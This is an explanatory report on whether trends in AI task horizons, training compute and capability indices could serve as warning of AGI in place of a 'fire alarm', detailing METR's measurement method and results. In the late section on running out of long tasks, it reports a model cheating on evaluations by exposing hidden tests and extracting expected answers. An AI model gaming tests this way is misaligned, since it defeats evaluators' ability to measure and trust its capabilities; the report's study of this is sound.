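# Benchmark trends and task-horizon extrapolation as substitutes for an AGI fire alarm

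## The claim that no alarm will sound, and what a substitute would have to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. People who expect it to be dangerous have argued for years over whether anyone will see it coming early enough to prepare. In a 2017 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that no event before AGI itself would make everyone agree that it was time to act. He called such an event a fire alarm. The other side points to measures of AI progress, such as the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish or the amount of computation used to train a model. Some of these measures have grown steadily for years, and people on this side argue that if the growth continues, the trends will give enough warning without a fire alarm.

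The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky's essay makes one claim about evidence and another about how people behave around others, and a chart is mostly relevant to the first.

### Evidence and permission

Yudkowsky's essay begins by observing that people leave a building when a fire alarm sounds but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though the smoke is better evidence of fire. The alarm is rather poor evidence, and he could not recall ever leaving a building for one and finding a fire. His explanation is that everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others heard it, so nobody risks looking foolish by getting up. He supports this with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting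 with two actors who feigned calm. Since the smoke was the same in both cases, seeing other people do nothing must have held the second group back.

The alarm adds common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from mutual knowledge, where each person knows the fact but may think that nobody else does. It gives the example of two diners at a picnic who both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that at least one face is dirty. The cook announces this fact and says he will keep ringing a bell until the messy diners have wiped their faces. At the first ring, neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have known she was the messy one and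 wiped her face. Each concludes that her own face must be dirty too, and at the second ring both wipe. They could not have begun this reasoning without the cook's announcement, which made what they both already knew common knowledge.

The effect appears in experiments as well as puzzles. The Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) describes an online game by Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and colleagues, in which players could take a small certain profit alone or try for a larger one that needed a partner's cooperation. About 15% tried to cooperate when they knew of the opportunity but not whether their partner did. The figure rose to about 50% with shared knowledge and 85% when a loudspeaker told everyone at once. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) finds that people handle the infinite regress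 mostly by inferring common knowledge from events that others witness openly alongside them. A striking event isn't enough on its own. Neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism through a gap in the curtains all know about it, but none knows that the others do.

In these simple games, everyone gains from cooperating and nobody disputes the payoffs. They support the claim that common knowledge matters a great deal for acting together, but they don't establish that it would be enough when people disagree about whether there is a fire.

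### Why every sign stays arguable

Yudkowsky was arguing against putting off work until AGI is closer, on the grounds that it is far off and nothing useful can be done yet. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply that if astronomers spotted a spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. Someone who sincerely meant to wait would have a schedule for what to do and how long before the landing to start. Yudkowsky thought that people who said "later" about AGI had no such schedule.

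Yudkowsky then argued that the right moment would not stand out. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. Wright and Fermi were better placed to judge than anyone else, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the leading project knows, and outsiders judge by what they know themselves. Outsiders also judge by how hard the work feels with present tools, and tools improve fast. When Yudkowsky asked how old the field's neural network results had to be before a single graduate student could reproduce any of them in a week, the usual answer was five years.

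Yudkowsky argued that people confidently say "decades" because they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. He did not claim that "fifty years" always means two, and people also said flight was decades away when it really was. Two famous misjudgments are weak evidence of how often experts misjudge.

He had some evidence that AI researchers were in this condition. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very distant, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. After a silence, they gave two tentative answers. One was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored between 50 and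 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which found that they gave a 50% chance of machines doing every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people within 121 years, but every *task* within 44. Those asked about occupations had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may explain some of the gap. It is still hard to see how people with a worked-out model of progress could produce both numbers.

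Yudkowsky's central claim is that there may well be smoke, but it "is always going to be arguable". When a program beat the best human players at Go, one could conclude either that AI had come further than expected or that Go was easier than expected. The second explanation is always available, and people tend to stop calling a task AI once a machine does it. Each breakthrough also leaves us as uncertain as before about how many more are needed.

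If someone rolls a twenty-sided die until a 1 comes up, the expected number of remaining rolls is 20 before the first roll, after fifty failures, and immediately before the roll that ends the game. A forecaster who says "twenty more" every time is correct, but the forecast can't warn anyone that the 1 is about to come up. If AGI is waiting on insights that arrive like this, no amount of watching will reveal that they are close.

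Yudkowsky concluded that there would be no universally accepted sign of AGI 10, 5 or 2 years before it arrived. He allowed that a flood of startling papers might make it respectable to say that AGI was ten years away, but he expected prominent people to keep disagreeing even then. Grace (2021), who disputes his account of fire alarms, interprets his thesis as saying that nothing will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is acceptable "instead of embarrassing".

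Near the end, the essay offers a way to tell the two problems apart. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and feel too uncertain to act. Now imagine that everyone else on Earth gives the same odds and agrees that a certain policy is the right response. If acting would then feel easy, uncertainty about the date was not the obstacle, because the probability is the same in both cases.

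Yudkowsky wrote that confident predictions of timing are rarely possible "beyond a one- or two-year horizon", which leaves room for some within it. Using a curve to predict events a year ahead would therefore do little to undermine his claim, but reliably predicting them four or five years ahead would count against it. Later estimates from him and his colleagues are still loose enough to fit almost any plan, including waiting. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI text that Yudkowsky co-wrote, does not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and describes it still being two decades away as only moderately surprising.

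### The reply from trends

The simplest answer is to extrapolate from a trend. If a quantity has grown at a steady rate for years, one can predict its next values now, without waiting for a dramatic event or having to agree on what it meant.

A substitute for the alarm usually relies on trends in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. The best-known trend comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, calls the growth in time horizons over roughly five years an "extremely robust systematic trend".

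An invented example is enough for the vocabulary. Say that today's best model can handle one-hour tasks, and that this length has a doubling time of six months, meaning that it takes six months to double. In two years the length doubles four times and reaches 16 hours. In three years it reaches 64. Plotted on an ordinary scale, the curve hugs the floor and then shoots up. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same amount, it is a straight line, and a straight line is easy to extend with a ruler. Extending it past the data is extrapolation. If *h* is the present length, *H* the length of interest and *d* the doubling time, the wait is

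*t* = *d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

Going from one-hour tasks to a working month of 160 hours takes about 7.3 doublings, or about 44 months if each doubling takes six months. It would take 29 months with a doubling time of four months and 59 with eight, so a two-month error in the doubling time moves the date by more than a year.

Benchmarks also saturate. If the longest task in the set takes 16 hours, then in about two years models will solve nearly every task, and the scores will no longer separate a good model from a better one. Unless somebody had built harder tasks by then, the remaining 20 months of the forecast would rest on extending the trend line without new measurements to check it.

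Even so, someone with this curve can do what Yudkowsky's panel could not and say what AI will still be unable to do in two years. They can predict that models will fail more than half the time on tasks much longer than 16 hours, and that prediction can turn out to be wrong. This makes the curve a real model of progress, of the sort Yudkowsky complained was missing.

It is less clear whether a task-horizon curve can show how many steps remain before AGI. The curve shows how far a measured ability has come, but it shows the remaining distance only if we know where AGI sits on the axis. Someone could be sure of the next six points and still not know how many more will follow before AGI, because they have no idea whether it corresponds to a task of a month, a century, or no task length at all.

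### What a substitute has to do

Yudkowsky complained that nobody had described an actual alarm and argued convincingly for how much time it would leave and which projects should start only then. Add his point about common knowledge, and there are three things to ask of anything that is meant to do an alarm's work:

1. Lead time. The warning has to come early enough for the response to be finished before the thing it warns of.
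2. Shared belief. The people who must act have to believe it, and know that the others believe it.
3. Instruction. It has to tell them when to do what.

A curve could give enough lead time and still fail the other two requirements. Suppose the invented chart is exactly right, the danger begins with month-long tasks, and the response is a licensing law that takes three years to pass and put into force. The warning comes 44 months ahead, which leaves eight months to spare.

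Suppose that the head of an AI company, the head of a rival company and a minister have each studied the chart in private and believe it. The first would slow down if the rival did, and the minister would propose the law if the companies would not call it hysterical. But none of them knows what the others think, and a more accurate chart would not help. Publishing it widely might, but everyone can know that a chart exists without knowing who takes it seriously.

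Something like this happens with forecasts that already have dates. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (wennerberg, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an AI able to match the researchers at an AI lab to arrive sometime in 2027. At a technology critic's book talk, wennerberg asked why activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centres seemed so disconnected, and the audience laughed. A single audience's laughter is thin evidence about the public.

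Earlier milestones also failed as alarms because people did not agree on what they signaled. According to AISafety.info's explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, people had at various times proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving as signs that AGI was close, but when AI reached each one, most people did not conclude that it was. By the same account, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow.

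People can also share a belief without doing much about it. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* describes a study in which researchers gave people figures on what others do about climate change, and saw no obvious effect on how much any group donated. The study's lead author, Kevin Tiede, concludes that such information alone is "likely not enough", though he thinks more time and a free choice of charity might have changed the result. A building's fire alarm has the advantage that schools drill children in what to do when it rings, so they don't have to work out a response.

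A line on a logarithmic chart has no such drill attached, and no point on it looks different from the one before. Two legislators could agree about every value on the invented chart, trust each other's judgment, and want the same law. But if one means to act when models reach 32-hour tasks and the other when they reach 64-hour tasks, then in month thirty one will think the law is due and the other will think it is six months early.

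## How task horizons are measured and what the trend shows

The two legislators agree on every value in their invented chart, but each value on METR's chart is an estimate with a margin of error. The margins are widest for the newest models, which are the ones a legislator would ask about, because of how METR estimates a model's task horizon in hours.

### From tasks to hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They wanted to measure both GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the agents of 2025 on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks could not provide one, because models saturate each new benchmark faster than the last. Developers also tend to build benchmarks from questions that current models get wrong, which makes comparisons with people unfair to the models. Kwa and colleagues chose human working time as the common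 unit.

METR began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97, from a collection called HCAST, take from a minute to thirty hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems from RE-Bench, each of which METR rates at eight hours. A typical nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One of the eight-hour tasks is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster. A program can score every task, which makes it practical to score thousands of attempts but excludes work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

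METR then timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, as they made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. On the two collections of longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR excluded the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow time affects the result less than it would in an ordinary average. For 21 tasks without human timings, the researchers estimated the length.

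Then agents attempt the same tasks. An agent here is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results to it. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task, because a model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. METR now does six runs per task, or roughly a thousand in all, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page with a running list of results. Reviewers then look for runs where the agent cheated and decide how to re-score them. The process takes at least a week or two for each model. Every result counts as a success or a failure, and if a task produces a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human expert level.

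The last step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer for people, along an S-shaped logistic curve:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ).

Here *p* is the probability that the agent succeeds and *t* is the human time for the task. The fit supplies the other two numbers for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of length. (Using another base for the logarithm would only rescale *β*.)

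Suppose an agent attempts each of four tasks eight times. The tasks take people 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, and the agent succeeds 7, 5, 3 and 1 times. On a logarithmic scale, the results are symmetrical around the midpoint between 1 and 4 hours, so *h* is 2 hours. The best-fitting *β* is about 0.62. The curve then predicts success rates of 87%, 65%, 35% and 13%, compared with actual rates of 88%, 63%, 38% and 13%.

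The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. For *p* to be 0.8, the expression inside σ must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing this by 0.62 gives 2.2, so the task must be 2.2 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% therefore reduces the agent's horizon from 2 hours to about 26 minutes.

The gap is about as wide for real models. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both had grown at nearly the same rate. *β* sets the ratio, so a steady ratio means that the curves have moved to the right without changing shape much. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that, if horizons double every seven months, agents will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of a given length about 14 months after earlier agents succeeded half the time.

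The smooth curve is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues saw success drop suddenly between the one-step tasks and the HCAST tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an outside reanalysis, finds that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

METR plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated the margins of error by randomly resampling the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs 10,000 times, repeating the calculation each time. They trust the slope more than any single horizon. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for machines, every model's horizon would be too long by a similar factor, which would raise the line on a logarithmic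 scale without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reached a similar view after allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. No variant of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, but the horizons themselves were less robust.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

A two-hour time horizon refers to the difficulty of tasks, measured by how long they take people, rather than how long the agent works. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

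The 50% in a model's time horizon is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on any one task can be very different. On METR's first set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would therefore not help on many tasks, and the time a task takes people is only a rough guide to which tasks those are.

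The horizon doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI can do either. METR's experts started each task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this using a few changes to METR's own code, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If that ratio held elsewhere, a two-hour task on METR's scale might take someone familiar with the work 7 to 24 minutes.

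Most jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. When it applied the method to other fields, it again found exponential growth, but from different levels. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

Kwa and colleagues rated each of their tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they had improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend isn't an artefact of tidy problems. However, even the messier tasks had clear instructions and automatic scoring, so the comparison doesn't show whether the trend holds for work that has neither.

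METR also warns that its chart is not a complete record of the strongest models. In May 2026 its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a horizon figure, and METR adds a figure only once a model is public. So the chart narrows the gap Yudkowsky described between outsiders and the leading project only for released models.

### The trend from 2019 to January 2026

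Kwa and colleagues estimated that the task horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, which they added in a revision of the paper, reached 110 minutes. METR's announcement of the work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), projected from the trend that within five years agents could do many software tasks that take people days or weeks.

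They also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 failures by GPT-4, the model repeated an action that had already failed. This happened in only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4. The counts are not directly comparable because o1 was failing at harder tasks, but they suggest that part of the growth in task horizons came from agents learning to recover from mistakes.

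As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of repairs to public software. Growth was again exponential, but with a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates explained the difference. Those estimates are for an engineer who already knows the code, and they may understate the length of the easier tasks in particular. Errors that are proportionally larger at one end of the range of task lengths change the slope of the trend, so the doubling time depends on how accurate the human times are across the whole range.

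METR kept measuring new models through 2025 and used the estimates to help judge risk. In November, it estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk step beyond GPT-5, partly because the estimate fit the trend.

In January 2026, METR replaced the tasks with a larger set called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference to the results. The table shows selected models, with 95% intervals in brackets where METR listed them. The Claude models are Anthropic's and the others are OpenAI's.

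| Model | Released | Horizon on the first set | Horizon on Time Horizon 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | – |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 minutes (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28 to 94) | 60 minutes (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48 to 165) | 121 minutes (74 to 201) |
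| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |

The doubling time estimated over the whole period hardly changed with the new tasks, from 195.8 days to 196.5. This is weaker confirmation than it looks because METR did not run the three oldest models on the new tasks. Both trend lines therefore share the same earliest points, which strongly affect their slopes.

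When METR expanded its task set, its estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165.3 days to 130.8. Older models had shorter horizons on the new set and newer models had longer ones, which made the trend steeper. Measured growth from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 was 54-fold on the original set and 91-fold on the expanded one. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the originals, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new estimate is just inside the old one's 95% interval of 129 to 211 days.

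On Time Horizon 1.1, the estimated doubling time shortens as the fit starts later. It is 196.5 days from 2019, 130.8 from 2023 and 88.6 from 2024. Steady exponential growth would give about the same figure for each start year. Growth may be faster than exponential, or it may have switched to a higher exponential rate around 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The newer tasks may also suit newer models better. These explanations lead to different forecasts. At the three rates, a tenfold increase in the time horizon takes about 21, 14 and 10 months.

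METR found that, for models up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than linear growth or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no slowdown and the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data could put the ceiling almost anywhere. This is a good reason not to predict a ceiling from these points, but there could still be one. The comparison also predates most of the steep stretch, so it is weak evidence on whether a hyperbola would fit better now.

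### Running out of long tasks

The first task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. Time Horizon 1.1 had 31, which lowered the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its horizon estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already describes the new set as "nearly saturated".

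Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR first estimated its task horizon at 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because the task set has few very long tasks and many of the human completion times for those tasks are guesses.

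The formula shows why the interval widens so fast. In a second example, a stronger agent attempts the same four invented tasks and succeeds 8, 8, 7 and 6 times out of eight. Its success rate never falls to 50%, so the fitted curve crosses that level beyond the longest task, at about 39 hours. If one of the six successful runs on the 16-hour task had failed, the estimate would have been about 22 hours. For the weaker agent in the earlier example, one extra success on the same task moves the horizon only from 2 hours to 2.5. METR has far more than four tasks, but it has the same problem whenever a model succeeds at most of the longest ones.

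One legislator meant to act at 32 hours and the other at 64, and both thresholds fall within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. From this one measurement, either legislator could claim that the time to act had already passed, or that it was at least two and a half doublings away.

The estimated horizon also depends heavily on the required success rate. Before the correction, METR estimated Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at 1 hour and 3 minutes. Its 50% horizon was about 14 times longer, whereas the usual ratio in the 2025 paper was four to six. In the same week that headlines could call Opus 4.6 a two-day system, a company that needed work done reliably would have had good reason to treat it as a one-hour system.

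On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR's rule and leaves every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours out of its trend fit. This keeps unreliable measurements out of the trend line, but it also excludes the strongest models, which would be the first to show a change of pace.

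Cheating made the horizon even harder to measure in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would decide its score, and in another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR concluded that Sol's measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such runs.

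The resulting time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how evaluators scored the cheating. At the doubling time since 2023, that gap is about twenty months of progress. More tasks would not remove this kind of uncertainty, because a run in which the agent copies the answer doesn't show whether it could have solved the problem honestly. Counting the run as a success may overstate the agent's ability, and counting it as a failure may understate it. According to METR, the prompts in the scaffold can also affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model.

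### The update of November 2026

By the autumn, METR was using other kinds of tests alongside the task horizon. Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released in September, METR (2026) tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The five tasks included a dataset of conceptual arguments and a contest to train a small language model on a limited budget.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's evidence on how far public models could accelerate AI research. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

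Growth continued on the extended scale. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which falls between January's estimates of 130.8 days for the trend since 2023 and 88.6 days for the trend since 2024. The doubling time reported in March 2025 was seven months, but most of the difference was already present in January's estimates, which measured the trend from later start dates, so the comparison does not show that the pace has doubled since March 2025. News reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months wrongly attribute the recent rate to the first paper.

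METR had to give up some precision to measure longer tasks. According to Faisal, the human completion times in the new task set are mostly estimates. Timing people on tasks this long takes a lot of expert time. About half of the attempts on METR's longer tasks failed in the 2025 study. If that rate held and failures lasted as long as successes, getting three successful timings of a 40-hour task would take around 240 hours. Ten such tasks would use nearly as much expert time as the entire original paper. The new tasks keep strong models within the measurable range, but because the times at the upper end are largely estimates, a consistent error in them would bend the trend line.

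The open-ended tasks cover work that had been left out because it could not be scored automatically. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Designing an evaluation is close to METR's own job and requires deciding what is worth measuring as well as building the test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

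The accounts of the first result appear to conflict. Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" in designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Faisal quotes the same two phrases, but according to the summary of that article, no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if the bar is a lower standard than usefulness, so that a design could pass and still not be one METR would choose to run. In both accounts, METR found no design it wanted to use, and the best models had improved a good deal within a year.

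The results show that AI is less capable at work where nobody can say for sure what a good answer looks like, but they are poor evidence for Faisal's conclusion that it is also improving far more slowly there. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be fast or slow, since the labels have no units, and two labels are too few to show a trend. Neither account gives an earlier score for the philosophical arguments.

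OpenAI also reported that week that its models did worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from company data that the gap is very large. Computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he wanted much more work before drawing firm conclusions.

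The judgment tasks would be hard to turn into a horizon like the one for software. The method needs dozens of tasks of many lengths, several runs on each, and a consistent pass mark. When experts have to read and grade each answer, every added run takes more of their time, and they may disagree about where the pass mark lies. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends in them to remain difficult to establish.

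## Training compute, capability indices and research speed as other warning curves

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers estimate it from how many chips a developer used, how fast they were and how long they ran. Because this doesn't require harder tests each year, METR's shortage of long tasks does not affect forecasts of training compute.

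### Training compute

Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to *Trends in AI*, a statistics page that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. As of mid-2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Grok 4 was by then about a year old, which suggests that developers no longer publish enough for outsiders to estimate their biggest runs.

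OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* reported that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled roughly every three and a half months since 2012, or about elevenfold a year. Extending that rate from 2020 to 2026 would have overestimated the growth by a factor of more than a hundred. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI counted systems of many kinds and Epoch AI's figure is for language models. Across all kinds of model since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year. Most of that growth came from higher spending, so a very fast rate is easier to sustain while training runs are still cheap.

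Because spending drives the growth in training compute, analysts can project it from investment plans as well as from past growth. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. Companies announce much of the spending in advance, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. An analyst can estimate capacity about two years ahead by counting the sites under construction, without extrapolating from past growth.

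The same figures suggest that fivefold annual growth in training compute will be hard to keep up, because the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year. Developers have made up part of the difference by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that leading models would reach around 2027. The rest of the difference has come from a few companies using a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI thinks this share could become much larger within a few years, after which those companies' computing power could grow only about as fast as total supply. Capital spending on AI is already near $1 trillion a year, so speeding up the supply would take dramatic economic changes. If both sources of extra growth ran out and nothing replaced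 them, a tenfold increase in training compute would take 30 months instead of 17.

A compute forecast can show in advance when a training run of a given size will become possible, and some laws use compute thresholds for this reason. It is much less useful for predicting which abilities the run will produce. In Epoch AI's data, compute grew at about the same rate before and after September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, yet measured capabilities began to rise more than twice as fast. The compute trend alone gave no reason to expect this acceleration.

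### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To detect such a change, researchers need a measure of ability that lasts for years, but Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three. It therefore built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from multiple benchmarks into a single score for each model. The mid-2026 version uses 41 benchmarks.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. The model's predicted score on the benchmark is then

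*score* = σ(*α* × (*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses and *α* sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The fitting program estimates all these numbers together. A model rates higher if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark rates as harder if capable models do badly on it. This sounds circular, but it works as long as enough models have taken more than one test.

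Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 88%. With *α* at 1 and the easy test's difficulty set to 0, the old model's capability is 0 and the newer one's is 2. The newer model also scores 27% on a hard test, which puts that test's difficulty at 3. A third model takes only the hard test and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. The first and third models can now be compared on one scale even though they never took the same test. The third model would score about 98% on the easy test, which could no longer distinguish it from better models, but the hard test allows the trend to be tracked further.

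The ECI has no outside unit like METR's human hours, and Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The model assumes that ten points near the top of the scale represent as much ability as ten near the bottom, which critics of such scales dispute. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in November 2026, and Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the new method gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

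The slope of the ECI has changed at least once. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether this was a real break. The researchers fitted eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted scores over the following six months. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best predicted the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep.

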